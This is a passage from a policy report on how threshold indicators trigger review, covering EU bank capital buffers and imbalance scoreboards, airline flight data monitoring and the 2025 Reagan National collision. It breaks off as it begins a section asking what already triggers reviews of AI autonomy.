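Countries still have to choose a buffer rate, and the credit gap usually plays little part in that choice. The Dutch central bank, for example, set its 2% rate in proportion to the worst accumulated losses of Dutch banks between 2007 and 2016, which came to €12 billion. It also wanted a buffer large enough to release in stages. Other countries used stress tests, which estimate how much capital banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. Unlike the gap's thresholds, these methods link the buffer to the size of possible losses.

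Buffers continued to grow in 2025 and 2026. Hungary, Latvia and Slovenia were due to reach their normal rates of 1% during 2025, and Spain and Poland theirs of 1% and 2% in the autumn of 2026. The ESRB's *Annual Report 2025*, which covers the year to March 2026, names increases in countercyclical buffers as the main reason capital rules tightened in a number of countries. The ECB's *Macroprudential measures* (2026) lists two further increases, to 1.25% in Lithuania in August 2027 and to 2.25% in Croatia that October. Jyotsna V reports in *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* that the Czech central bank will raise its rate to 1.5% in July 2027 because of strong lending, rising debt and higher house prices. Denmark's rate is 2.5% and should stay there, according to the Systemic Risk Council's *Countercyclical capital buffer*.

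The law does not yet reflect this practice. As amended in 2019, the directive required authorities to keep calculating a guide that many of them no longer used to set the rate. In a press release, the ESRB (2025) suggested clarifying the European rules, notably by making the credit gap and other credit indicators less prominent.

### A scoreboard that leads to reviews

The EU also checks countries against thresholds before deciding whether to investigate. In 2011, during the euro crisis, it set up the macroeconomic imbalance procedure (Regulation 1176/2011) to detect problems such as excessive debt, housing bubbles and large trade deficits before they spread. Each year the European Commission checks every member state against a scoreboard of indicators, each with its own threshold. For most of the procedure's first decade, the thresholds included private debt of 133% of GDP and an average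 current account deficit of 4% of GDP over three years.

A country can cross several thresholds without facing an in-depth review, because the regulation forbids the Commission to draw conclusions from a mechanical reading of the scoreboard. The Commission's economists consider how serious each reading is, whether it is getting worse and what other data show, and the Commission then decides which countries need a review. This discretion helps when a reading has an innocent explanation, but it also means that nobody can tell from the published thresholds alone which countries will be reviewed.

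An in-depth review has three main possible results: no imbalances, imbalances, or excessive imbalances. If the imbalances are excessive, the Commission can recommend opening an excessive imbalance procedure, in which the country must submit a plan to correct the problem. A euro-area country that repeatedly fails to comply can be fined 0.1% of its GDP each year.

In 2017 the Commission reviewed 13 countries and found imbalances in 12. It called the imbalances excessive in six of them but didn't recommend the stronger procedure for any. It also classed Italy's imbalances as excessive every year from 2014 to 2023 without recommending the procedure. By 2025 no country had faced it. The European Court of Auditors had already criticised this in 2018 and wanted the Commission either to recommend the procedure when excessive imbalances persist or to explain publicly why it hadn't.

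The reviews still had some effect, since they fed into the EU's annual policy recommendations to each country, and a government may prefer to act before matters get worse. But those recommendations carry no penalty unless the Commission is prepared to use the stronger procedure. The scoreboard did lead to investigations, often of the same problems year after year. The weak point came later, when the Commission, which had itself found the excessive imbalance, had to decide whether to confront the member state about it.

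## How do airlines choose the limits that flag a flight?

Financial authorities had a few dozen crises to learn from, but a large airline can collect data from hundreds of ordinary flights every day. Nearly all of these flights end safely, and the airline has to decide which ones someone should look at. Flight data monitoring uses this data to find hazards before they cause an accident. Its software logs an exceedance whenever a value passes the limit in a written rule.

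EU law requires a flight data monitoring programme for commercial aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 27,000 kg, and for offshore helicopters that must carry a flight data recorder, according to the *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. The British rule, UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, has the same weight limit. Both require the programme to be non-punitive, because pilots who fear punishment may stop cooperating. The international standard, which Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025) quotes, also covers aeroplanes above 15,000 kg with more than 19 seats if they receive their first certificate of airworthiness in 2027 or later.

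The American programme is voluntary. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), an airline needs official approval only if it wants protection from penalties based on its own data.

### From the recorder to the analyst

Sensors around the aircraft feed a unit that sends out two streams of data. One goes to the crash-protected recorder, which typically overwrites itself after 25 or 50 hours. The other, often more detailed, goes to a quick access recorder, which stores it on a memory card or transmits it wirelessly after landing. *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), a guide from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes how software on the ground converts the binary data into units such as knots and degrees, checks the data's quality and applies the rules that flag exceedances. An analyst then checks whether each exceedance is genuine,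 since a faulty sensor can produce one on a normal flight.

The software can also save measurements from every flight, such as the force of the touchdown, whether or not they cross a threshold. The airline uses these measurements as its baseline and can see a gradual change in them before any flight crosses a threshold.

The recordings contain little or nothing about visibility, nearby traffic, conversations with air traffic control or how tired the crew was, all of which an investigator would want to know.

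### Broad and specialised rules

Before choosing a threshold, an airline has to decide what the rule should detect. EOFDM's *Flight Data Monitoring Analysis Techniques and Principles* (2021), from a voluntary forum of European operators, distinguishes broad rules from specialised ones. A broad rule detects an unsafe outcome, or the approach to one, whatever the cause. A specialised rule detects a particular departure from procedure or accepted practice.

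The forum's example of a broad rule flags landings in which the aircraft is nearing the end of the runway too fast. One way to write such a rule is to calculate the steady deceleration needed to stop in time:

deceleration needed = speed² / (2 × runway remaining)

An aircraft moving at 40 metres per second (78 knots) with 800 metres of runway left needs to slow by 1 metre per second every second to stop before the end. With 400 metres left, it needs to slow by 2. A threshold of 1.5 would flag only the second landing. It would do so whether the pilot had touched down late, landed fast or braked too little, so the analyst would still have to work out the cause.

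A specialised rule might flag an aircraft that crosses the start of the runway at too high a ground speed. The rule identifies the error at once, but it also flags landings on runways long enough that the extra speed poses no immediate risk. It would miss an aircraft that arrived at the right speed but floated halfway down the runway before touching down.

Rules that each target one cause of a problem can miss other causes. An aircraft may use too much runway because the crew set too little thrust, someone pressed the brakes by mistake, or the pilot raised the nose (rotated) too late or too slowly. Rules for low thrust and late rotation would not flag a take-off lengthened by the brakes, but a rule on take-off distance would.

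EOFDM recommends starting with a small set of broad rules that cover every phase of flight and the main kinds of accident, then adding specialised rules for particular risks. Broad rules are better at catching unforeseen problems, while specialised rules are better for tracking a known problem, such as a faulty piloting technique.

### Inside one rule

A rule against taxiing too fast is simple enough to examine part by part. EOFDM uses this example without specifying numbers, so the 30 knots and three seconds here are invented.

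| Part of the rule | Taxi speed example |
| --- | --- |
| Data | Ground speed, and whether the aircraft is on the ground |
| Search window | Taxiing only |
| Trigger condition | Ground speed above 30 knots |
| Confirmation time | The condition must hold for three seconds |

Each part can go wrong. The data must suit the purpose, and airspeed would be a poor choice here because the probes that measure it are inaccurate at low speed. It must also be recorded often enough. Suppose a rule checks whether an aircraft has exceeded the speed limit for its flaps, but the recorder stores airspeed only once every four seconds. An aircraft gaining 2 knots a second could be almost 8 knots over the limit before a reading showed it, and a brief exceedance might not show up at all.

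The search window restricts the rule to the part of the flight where it applies. An aircraft leaving the runway by a high-speed exit is often moving faster than normal taxi speed. If the software treats this as taxiing, it will log an exceedance for a normal manoeuvre. A window can also exclude the event the rule is meant to find. If the software counts a flight as starting only once the aircraft is airborne, it can't detect a rejected take-off.

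One helicopter rule measured how quickly the nose moved at take-off, but only while ground speed was 15 knots or less. Some helicopters didn't record ground speed, so the rule returned a rate of zero for many flights and produced many invalid exceedances. Changing the condition to an airspeed of 40 knots or less fixed most of these errors.

The confirmation time filters out momentary errors. Suppose the recorder stores ground speed once a second and a taxiing aircraft's readings are 28, 29, 74, 29 and 28 knots. The 74 is almost certainly a sensor error, and the rule ignores it because it lasts for only one reading. If another aircraft's readings are 29, 31, 32, 33 and 32 knots, its speed stays above the 30-knot limit long enough for the software to log an exceedance.

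This filter also misses genuine exceedances that are brief. A three-second confirmation time would make a hard-landing rule useless, because the force of a touchdown peaks for only a fraction of a second. Another safeguard is to require two conditions at once. For example, a rule can count a terrain warning only if both the spoken alert and the warning light appear in the data.

### Three sources of limits

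Published lists of rules usually leave the threshold blank. The FAA's template for steep banking after take-off is "roll above x degrees for x seconds" between two heights, and the airline fills in each x. The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* lists "excessive bank" separately for several height bands, also without figures. Software suppliers provide ready-made values, but EOFDM warns that nobody certifies this software and that the airline remains responsible for checking it.

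EOFDM's *Guidance for the Implementation of Flight Data Monitoring Precursors* (2022), which covers conditions that can lead to an accident, lists three sources for the limits.

Airlines start with the manufacturer's physical limits in the aircraft's manuals, such as the highest speed at which the crew may extend the flaps or the landing force above which engineers must inspect the aircraft. For the Airbus A320, the guidance puts the hard-landing limit at 2.6 g, where 1 g is the normal pull of gravity.

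The airline's own operating procedures set limits for things like taxi speed and the rate of descent during an approach. An airline can set its lowest threshold at the procedural limit, or slightly above or below it, depending on whether it wants to know about tiny exceedances. It can then add higher thresholds at, for example, 10% and 20% above the limit, which would be 33 and 36 knots for a taxi limit of 30 knots. The UK CAA gives the example of an airline that requires the aircraft to be ready for landing by 1,000 feet. Thresholds at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet would separate crews who were slightly late from those who were exceptionally late.

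Some quantities have no limit in either place. For example, no manual gives the roll rate at which an airline should suspect that an aircraft hit another's wake. In such cases, the airline can plot the values from its past flights and set the threshold to flag a chosen share of them, such as 0.1%. An airline with 200,000 flights a year would then flag about 200. EOFDM advises airlines to consider what they will do with the flagged flights when choosing this share, much as drug regulators set their thresholds to suit their staff capacity.

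### Engineering limits and limits from past behaviour

A manufacturer's limit has a physical basis and doesn't depend on how pilots usually fly. If an airline's landings become harder, more of them will exceed 2.6 g and the airline will see the increase. But engineers set such limits to protect the aircraft, and a landing can be gentle on the structure and still stop dangerously close to the end of the runway.

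A limit based on past flights flags what is unusual, which may or may not be dangerous. For example, a limit set to flag the most extreme flight in a thousand will flag one even if all thousand were safe. If a risky habit is common, such a limit will not flag it.

It can also hide a gradual change if the airline recalculates it every year, just as the credit gap's trend can hide a long boom. Pilots might slowly adopt a rougher technique while the software kept flagging about 200 flights a year. With a fixed threshold, the number of exceedances would rise.

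Procedural limits fall between the two. People set them for a reason, often safety, but can later change them, and the thresholds must then change too.

A threshold for single flights also does not determine how many exceedances are too many. After a Boeing 767 landed hard at Bristol in 2010, investigators found that the operator had an unusually high rate of hard landings on one of the airport's runways. According to the UK CAA, the operator had analysed its landings by airport, which concealed the difference between runways, and had set no threshold for the rate of hard landings. The CAA now recommends analysing landings by runway and setting a maximum rate as well as a limit for individual landings.

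### Above or below 2.1 g

EOFDM's hard-landing example shows how the same measurement can serve as an early warning or a record of harm. EOFDM assumes a manufacturer's limit of 2.1 g for the aircraft.

With a threshold below the 2.1 g limit, say 1.8 g, the rule flags landings that came close to the limit. A landing at 1.9 g doesn't require an inspection, but it came within 0.2 g of the limit, so the count of such landings is a leading indicator. With a threshold above 2.1 g, the rule flags only landings that have already broken the limit, and shows by how much. Every genuine exceedance then requires action under the maintenance instructions, so the airline wastes little effort. But the count is a lagging indicator, because the hard landing has already happened and the aircraft may be damaged.

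The lower threshold also makes a change easier to detect. Suppose that in a typical batch of 10,000 landings, 60 exceed 1.8 g and 3 exceed 2.1 g. Such counts commonly vary by chance by about their square root, roughly 8 for the first and 2 for the second. If both kinds of landing become 50% more common, the first count rises to about 90, far more than chance would explain. The second rises to 4 or 5, which could easily be due to chance.

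EOFDM's guidance on precursors advises airlines to make their safety thresholds stricter than the limits that trigger maintenance, so that they can follow trends. Most rules can have several thresholds, so an airline can use both kinds of limit. For an A320, it might set two thresholds below 2.6 g and use 2.6 g itself for the most severe category, so that engineers still hear about the worst landings.

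The same distinction applies to other hazards, such as mid-air collisions. A leading indicator could count aircraft that climb very fast, while a lagging one could count aircraft that flew through the altitude they were supposed to hold.

### Severity from level 0 to level 3

When a rule has several thresholds, the airline needs a common scale so that "level 2" means the same thing for a landing as for an approach. EOFDM offers a four-level scale. Its examples all concern an aircraft descending towards the ground, and most use the terrain warning system, which alerts the crew when the aircraft is at risk of flying into terrain.

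| Level | What the threshold indicates | Example | How often to expect it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A deviation from procedure or accepted practice | The aircraft briefly and slightly exceeds the recommended rate of descent on approach | No set frequency; not necessarily a hazard |
| 1 | The flight approached or exceeded at least one of the main safeguards | The system gives a "sink rate" alert | Possibly often enough to show a trend |
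| 2 | The safety margin has gone, or only the last barrier remains | The system gives a "pull up" alert | Rarely |
| 3 | The undesired state occurred | The system gives a "pull up" alert and the aircraft comes within a set distance of the ground | Extremely rarely |

At level 2, the crew would probably notice the problem and report it themselves. A level 3 threshold may lie beyond the point where the aircraft's protection systems should already have acted. EOFDM expects closer examination at higher levels, from watching trends at level 0 to a full investigation at level 3.

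Some airlines combine the levels into one score by giving each a weight, and the result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one runway has 20 exceedances at level 1 and another has four at level 2. If level 1 counts as 1 and level 2 as 3, the first runway looks worse, by 20 to 12. If level 2 counts as 10 instead, the second does, by 40 to 20. EOFDM therefore asks airlines to have a reason for the weights they choose.

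### Why severity is not risk

EOFDM warns that a severity level alone doesn't indicate risk. Software assigns the level by comparing flight data with thresholds. To assess the risk, someone has to judge from the circumstances what could have happened next and how likely it was.

The risk of a steep bank depends on the aircraft's height. The UK CAA suggests a rule of thumb in which a bank of 50 degrees at 400 feet carries as much risk as a ground proximity warning, while 30 degrees at 5,000 feet carries a tenth as much. An airline can account for height in its rules, but other circumstances are harder to include. The FAA gives the example of a normal flight that deviates far from the radio beam guiding it to one runway because the crew is deliberately moving across to a parallel one.

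A harmless outcome can also be misleading. A crew that lands far down the runway after a hurried approach may stop in time only because the surface gives good grip. On a slippery runway the same landing might have run off the end, so the UK CAA treats it as an incident with high potential risk. Some dangerous events, such as a near-collision with a vehicle on the ground, have no severity level because they leave no clear trace in the data. To assess their risk, the analyst may need the crew's report, the weather and records of other traffic.

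### Testing a rule before relying on it

A rule that looks sensible may still miss real problems or flag harmless flights. In EOFDM's example testing plan, the airline checks for both errors before using the rule.

The airline first runs the rule on flights in which it knows the event occurred, usually because a crew reported it. The rule should flag most of them. If it flags 18 out of 20, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Like the drug regulators' tests against known side effects, this test relies on events that somebody noticed.

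The airline then runs the rule on a week or a month of ordinary flights and counts the nuisance alarms to see how much work the rule will create. If 1,000 flights produce 15 alarms and 12 are false, the positive predictive value is 20%. An airline with 50,000 flights a year would have to check about 750 alarms from this rule, which would take 250 hours at 20 minutes each.

The airline then tests the rule on more flights and more types of aircraft, because a small sample can make a rule look better than it is. If a rule gives no false alarms in 1,000 flights, its true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 per 1,000. Two aircraft of the same model may also record their data differently, so EOFDM recommends testing the rule on every recording format in the fleet.

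Rules for detecting rare events are difficult to test because the airline may have no examples of the event. The airline can temporarily lower the threshold until normal flights trigger the rule, check that it works, and then restore the proper value. Maintenance and check flights can also help, because they often include unusual manoeuvres. To look for false alarms, the airline can test the rule on flights that don't contain the event but do contain manoeuvres that might wrongly trigger it. A very small operator may never have enough data for reliable statistics, so it may have to review each flight in detail.

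EOFDM also recommends a formal approval process that includes people from flight operations and training, who know what counts as acceptable flying. The safety manager should confirm that the rule addresses the intended risk. Nuisance alarms will still occur, so analysts mark each exceedance as valid or invalid and leave the invalid ones out of the statistics. They should check every severe event of a type expected to be rare.

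### Recording the reasons and revising the rule

EOFDM asks airlines to record, for every rule in use, the risk it addresses, the date it came into force, the flights it covers, and its thresholds and the reasons for them. Without the reasons, a later analyst who finds a threshold of 1.8 g can't tell whether it reflects an engineering margin, an old procedure or a guess. From late 2027, European guidance will also require airlines to be able to produce documentation of their rules.

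When an airline changes a procedure, it also has to change the rule that flags breaches of it. Suppose it lowers its maximum taxi speed from 30 to 25 knots. Until the rule is updated, the software won't log a crew that breaks the new procedure by taxiing at 28 knots. After the update, the number of exceedances may jump even though nobody is taxiing any faster. EOFDM advises running the revised rule on all flights since the new procedure took effect and recording what changed, when and why. The FAA warns that a trend becomes less useful when it mixes exceedances from old and new definitions. The UK CAA recommends keeping earlier versions of each rule on record with the trends they produced.

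Airlines also need to review their set of rules from time to time, because a new airport, a new aircraft type or a major change in training can create risks that no existing rule covers.

A rule may work well everywhere except at one airport, where an unusual departure route keeps triggering it. The UK CAA suggests adding a condition for that airport so the airline can keep the rule everywhere else. It also says the airline may need to reconsider whether an approved procedure is safe if the procedure keeps producing exceedances.

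## What review follows a flagged flight, and what happens when nobody has to look?

Software first logs an exceedance. An analyst then has to confirm it, somebody may need to ask the crew what happened, and the airline has to decide whether to change anything. European regulators have set deadlines for the early steps. Near Washington's Reagan National Airport, aeroplanes and helicopters passed close to each other thousands of times, and nobody with the power to change the routes acted on the danger until a collision in January 2025 killed 67 people.

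### From the software log to the safety review board

The analyst first decides whether the exceedance is valid. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), which covers offshore helicopters and largely matches the text for aeroplanes, defines this as determining whether an event "genuinely reflects a deviation that is considered abnormal for the flight". This requires accurate data and a manoeuvre that is unusual in the circumstances.

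Suppose a rule flags any descent faster than 1,000 feet per minute below a height of 500 feet. An aeroplane flying at 120 knots down the usual 3-degree slope descends at about 640 feet per minute. At an airport where obstacles require a 5.5-degree slope, the same speed gives about 1,170 feet per minute, so the rule would flag every normal approach. The analyst would mark those exceedances as invalid.

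If the descent really was abnormal, the analyst has to find out why. The recordings leave out much of the context, so EOFDM's *Breaking the Silos* (2024) suggests combining them with other data, such as records of runway condition, aircraft maintenance and the crew's working hours over the previous 72 hours. A gust, a late instruction from air traffic control and a tired pilot can all cause the same steep descent, but each calls for a different response.

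Sometimes only the crew can explain a flagged event, so someone has to find out who was flying. Airlines usually give that job to a trusted intermediary, called the gatekeeper in American guidance. The gatekeeper, normally a member of the pilots' association, can link a recording to a crew, while the other analysts see no names. The gatekeeper asks the pilots for their account and passes it on without identifying them. European airlines can use any third party that both management and pilots accept.

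The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring* makes the airline's safety manager responsible for identifying and assessing problems and passing each one to the manager in charge of the relevant process. For instance, if crews descend too steeply because of how the airline trains them, the problem goes to the head of training. The manager who receives the problem should then take practicable action within a time that reflects its severity.

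The safety review board is above these managers. It is a committee of department heads that the airline's accountable executive normally chairs. The board checks that the airline's safety work is effective and that managers act in time, but it doesn't examine individual flights. EASA's December 2025 changes explicitly made flight data monitoring part of the board's responsibilities as well as the safety manager's.

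On the European operators' severity scale, a level 0 deviation only adds to a trend, and a level 1 exceedance deserves a closer look. At level 2, which includes "pull up" warnings, the analyst should check the individual flight promptly. A level 3 exceedance calls for a full investigation. EASA lists "pull up" warnings as examples of significant events, which operators should validate first.

Many small exceedances can also start a review. EASA advises that an operator may need to do a formal risk assessment if events become much more frequent or more severe. After making a change, the operator should check that the risk has fallen and hasn't moved elsewhere. For example, telling crews to touch down earlier might prevent overruns but cause more hard landings.

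### Protection from punishment

Flight data monitoring must be non-punitive. This rule matters when the gatekeeper calls, because pilots can decline to explain the recorded data even though they can't stop the recorder. The Uganda CAA has the same rule and cites the international standard on protecting the sources of safety data.

Some software also produces confidential reports that let pilots review their own flights. EASA advises that these reports should show how well a pilot kept to procedures and aircraft limits rather than rank the pilot against colleagues.

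The protection has limits. Under the EU's legal principle of "just culture", which EOFDM quotes, employers don't punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but they don't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Each airline agrees a procedure with its pilots' representatives for deciding when to disclose a crew's identity. The old European text described this as withdrawing "protection of the information source", but EASA has replaced that phrase with a plain statement that crew identity may be disclosed. In the United States, the protection that comes with an officially approved programme doesn't cover criminal or deliberate acts.

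Anonymity is also hard to maintain in a small company, where anyone who knows the roster can work out who flew. One commenter told EASA that preventing disclosure doesn't work for small operators. The agency replied that small operators should still restrict identified data to specifically authorised staff. Another commenter feared that processing data within a week would make offshore helicopter crews easier to identify. EASA answered that crews should be protected by rules about who can see and use the data, which don't require a delay.

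### Europe's new deadlines

EASA adopted its changes on 2 December 2025 in *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R*. It had found that the existing standards set no minimum performance for collecting, processing or analysing flight data, and no minimum set of risks to monitor. They also contained outdated examples and gave little guidance on connecting flight data monitoring with the rest of an airline's safety work. EASA also thought it needed to clarify how airlines should protect the data when they use it for purposes other than safety.

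One incident behind the changes involved an Airbus A340 at Bogotá in March 2017. French investigators recommended that European operators monitor take-off performance, or at least long take-offs. An airline with no rule for long take-offs will not log them as exceedances, however carefully it reviews the others.

Under the new text for helicopters, the operator's core rules should cover its most significant risks as far as possible. They should detect departures from normal practice, as well as events serious enough to require a report or an unscheduled inspection. For helicopters that received their first airworthiness certificate in 2016 or later, EASA lists four risks that the programme should monitor where the data allow:

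- aircraft upset, meaning a dangerous loss of normal flight attitude;
- collision with terrain;
- collision with an obstacle in flight, during take-off or during landing;
- leaving the touchdown and lift-off area during take-off or landing.

The operator should also monitor signs that the aircraft may no longer be airworthy. Aeroplane operators have a similar duty to monitor the risks they all share, such as those in the agency's annual safety review.

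A "significant FDM event" is one of the most serious departures from standard operating procedures, or a circumstance that may affect the aircraft's airworthiness. The helicopter text sets these targets for finding and checking such events:

| Step | Target |
| --- | --- |
| Collecting valid data | At least 80% of flights over 12 months, or 60% for operators with fewer than 20 aircraft |
| Noticing that an aircraft has stopped supplying data | Within 22 days, or before it makes 10 more flights |
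| Correcting that failure | Within 120 days of noticing it |
| Processing collected flights | At least 80% within 22 days, or before the aircraft makes 10 more flights |
| Validating significant events | At least 80% within 15 days of detection |

These are minimum targets, and together they allow large gaps. If an operator collected data from 80% of its flights, processed 80% of those on time and validated 80% of the significant events on time, only about 51% of all significant events (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would get a timely check. Even those checks could come 37 days after the flight. One aircraft could also go unmonitored for 142 days before the operator missed a deadline.

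EASA had first proposed stricter limits for aeroplanes, including 15 days for processing and an 80% collection target for each aircraft. Operators objected that spare parts can take a long time to arrive, and that business jets fly rarely and often land in different places. The agency relaxed both limits. It rejected a suggestion to include target rates for events, because the rate depends on how an operator defines an event and because small operators have too few flights to measure one reliably. The new standards therefore set a time limit for checking a significant event but no limit on the number of events.

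The standards are formally non-binding, and an operator can show that it complies with the law in another way. They apply from 1 January 2028, which gives operators time to update software and, where necessary, renegotiate agreements with pilots. Some provisions that might require new equipment apply only to aircraft that receive their first airworthiness certificate in 2029 or later.

The four helicopter risks don't include a collision with another aircraft. EOFDM gives near-collisions as an example of incidents in which flight data isn't enough even to establish what happened. The analyst needs data that covers both aircraft, such as radar.

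### Close encounters at Reagan National

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River. All 64 people on the aeroplane and all three on the helicopter died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, published its findings a year later in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

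The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. At that height over the shoreline, a helicopter would pass about 75 feet below an aeroplane on the normal approach to runway 33. The NTSB found that the helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, an error larger than that 75-foot gap.

Controllers at the airport relied heavily on visual separation, in which a pilot reports seeing another aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The helicopter's instructor pilot said he had the jet in sight, but he had probably identified the wrong aircraft.

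Radar had recorded many earlier encounters between commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The NTSB gives three counts for October 2021 to December 2024.

| Horizontal distance | Vertical distance | Events | Average per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 nautical mile (1,852 m) | Under 400 feet (122 m) | 15,214 | 390 |
| Under 600 feet (183 m) | Under 400 feet (122 m) | 210 | 5.4 |
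| Under 1,500 feet (457 m) | Under 200 feet (61 m) | 85 | 2.2 |

The largest group, of 15,214, includes the two smaller ones and amounts to 1.6% of the 944,179 commercial operations in the period. The group of 85 is about one in 11,000 operations, and all 85 happened as the aeroplane was arriving.

Radar doesn't show whether the pilots could see each other, so many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine uses of visual separation. The 85 are harder to dismiss as routine, because an altimeter error of 100 feet would be at least half the vertical gap between the aircraft.

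### Who held the data

No organisation routinely added up these encounters before the accident. The data were spread among several organisations, some of which had access to very little.

| Organisation | What it could see | What it didn't do or couldn't see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The FAA's air traffic organisation | Radar tracks, automated risk alerts, and reports from controllers and pilots | Didn't use radar data to track close encounters or helicopters flying too high |
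| ASIAS, a data-sharing programme that the FAA supports | Flight data and reports from airlines, and the FAA's data on aircraft distances | Didn't actively monitor those distances |
| PSA Airlines | Its own flight data and pilots' reports, and shared airline data that arrived three to six months late | Had no access to the radar-based distances |
| The US Army | Its own accident and near-miss reports, and helicopter data for maintenance | Didn't monitor how crews flew, and didn't take part in ASIAS |

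Confidentiality made some of the evidence harder to use. Even the NTSB received only high-level summaries of the pilots' and controllers' voluntary reports in ASIAS, without identifying details.

One commonly used indicator made Reagan National look safer than average. When two aircraft get dangerously close, an airliner's collision avoidance system can tell the pilots to climb or descend. It did so 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But to avoid nuisance alerts, the system suppresses these instructions when a descending aircraft is below 900 feet, so it could give none where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. ASIAS had identified some risk near bridges farther from the airport, but records of these instructions couldn't show the danger closer in.

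Voluntary reports also captured only a small share of close calls with helicopters near the airport. Airline pilots filed about 18 such reports a year from February 2020 to October 2024. Pilots may not notice an encounter, or may see no reason to report it if they believe they have the other aircraft safely in sight.

### The threshold and the duties that already existed

The FAA's ARIA software scans radar data for aircraft within 8.33 nautical miles of each other and scores each encounter on the current distance, the projected closest distance and how fast the gap is closing. If the score crosses a threshold, the encounter goes to a quality assurance team.

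From June 2022 to May 2025, the software sent reviewers 874 encounters near Reagan National, about 24 a month. The reviewers classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls during that time. The NTSB found that the reviews were subjective and focused mostly on whether anyone had broken the rules. Aircraft using visual separation can pass very close without breaking any rules. A manager also acknowledged that reviewers might disagree about how likely a collision had been and didn't normally search for voluntary reports on the same events.

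In 2022 the FAA introduced another process, meant to look for causes in both individual encounters and the combined data. It withdrew the process for revision after three months and was still testing it in limited areas when the NTSB reported.

FAA rules also required regional directors to review helicopter route charts every year. The agency couldn't produce any record of these reviews for the Washington area. The NTSB concluded that the reviews would have been a chance to notice how close Route 4 came to the runway 33 approach.

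After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013, close to where the 2025 accident happened, the control tower formed a helicopter working group. The group proposed moving or eliminating the part of Route 4 beside the airport. Nothing changed, and members recalled that senior management didn't explain why. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

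In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they had one controller handle both helicopters and landing aeroplanes. One controller was doing both jobs on the night of the accident. The NTSB concluded that supervisors were less likely to consider the risk without the logging requirement.

Some current and former air traffic staff also told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would speak to them only after her retirement was final.

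### What the Army didn't monitor

Army crews often flew above the altitude limits on the helicopter routes, and the Army didn't know how common this was. Military flights made up about 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport. On the northern part of Route 4, 260 of 523 helicopter flights (about half) went above the published altitude at least once between January 2024 and the end of January 2025. The Route 4 counts come from FAA radar data and don't separate military flights from civilian ones.

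The Army collected data from its Black Hawks but used it only for maintenance. Defense Department policy required a flight data monitoring programme, but an Army official testified that the defence secretary's office had declined to fund one. In Britain, *RA1208 Issue 2* similarly requires those responsible for military flying to introduce and maintain a programme for aircraft that can supply the data.

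The helicopter crew's brigade had received no hazard reports from its pilots in the year before the accident. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to be the reason, because the NTSB found a generally non-punitive climate in the brigade. The brigade's safety staff also had little time to look for problems. Until shortly before the accident, the brigade had one full-time safety manager for five battalions, and he could spend only half his time on flight safety.

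The NTSB concluded that if Army safety staff had analysed the flight data, they would probably have noticed how often helicopters flew too high and tried to find out why. That might have led them to the altimeter errors.

### Would a threshold with a named reviewer have helped?

The NTSB found that several sources of data showed a risk of collision before the accident, but organisations failed to recognise it because they had limited access to the data and used it poorly. These findings suggest that a threshold with a named reviewer would have helped. For example, the FAA could have required a particular official to review the route whenever a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane passed within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. There were 2.2 such events a month, so the official would have had reason to look at Route 4 long before January 2025.

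But the FAA already had a threshold and reviewers for individual encounters, and it had directors who were supposed to review the charts. Another review might also have failed if the official had asked only whether each crew followed the rules, or if nobody had checked that the reviews took place. The official would also have needed the authority to move or close the route, which the tower's controllers didn't have.

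If the FAA had looked only for a rise above the usual number of encounters, it might have treated 390 a month as normal.

### Recommendations and the response so far

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026. Several of them concern safety data:

- The FAA should define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of these encounters and their locations.
- It should promptly notify everyone involved in a near-collision or an event that sets off a collision avoidance instruction.
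- The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit safety management and data sharing in the FAA's air traffic organisation.
- The Army should monitor flight data from the helicopters it flies in the national airspace, and find out why its pilots rarely file safety reports.

Notification could help because a helicopter crew may otherwise never learn that it triggered an instruction in another aircraft's cockpit. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that it had been involved in such events. The public database would let outsiders count close encounters for the first time, but the recommendation doesn't set a number of encounters that would require anyone to act.

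The FAA restricted helicopter traffic immediately after the accident and removed the stretch of Route 4 beside the airport from its charts in March 2025. It also used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes, but left Reagan National out of that analysis. On 16 January 2026, the agency told the NTSB that it had studied the Washington airspace in depth and made further changes to the routes. It had not handed over the study when the final report came out later that month. The FAA also plans to replace its branches' separate safety management systems with a single one.

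The Army changed its reporting system in 2025 so that every safety report now goes to the pilot's unit safety officer, who has to respond. The NTSB describes no new Army programme for monitoring flight data.

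## What already triggers a review of AI autonomy?

Under the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI laws of the EU, California and New York, reviews begin for reasons such as a new model, the computing power used to train it, a dangerous ability or an incident. As of December 2026, none of these policies or laws sets a level of autonomy, measured by running time, share of unapproved actions or breadth of permissions, at which somebody must review a product. Similarly, the FAA had radar records of thousands of close encounters near Reagan National, but there was no set number at which anyone had to reconsider the helicopter route.

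### What the developers' policies watch

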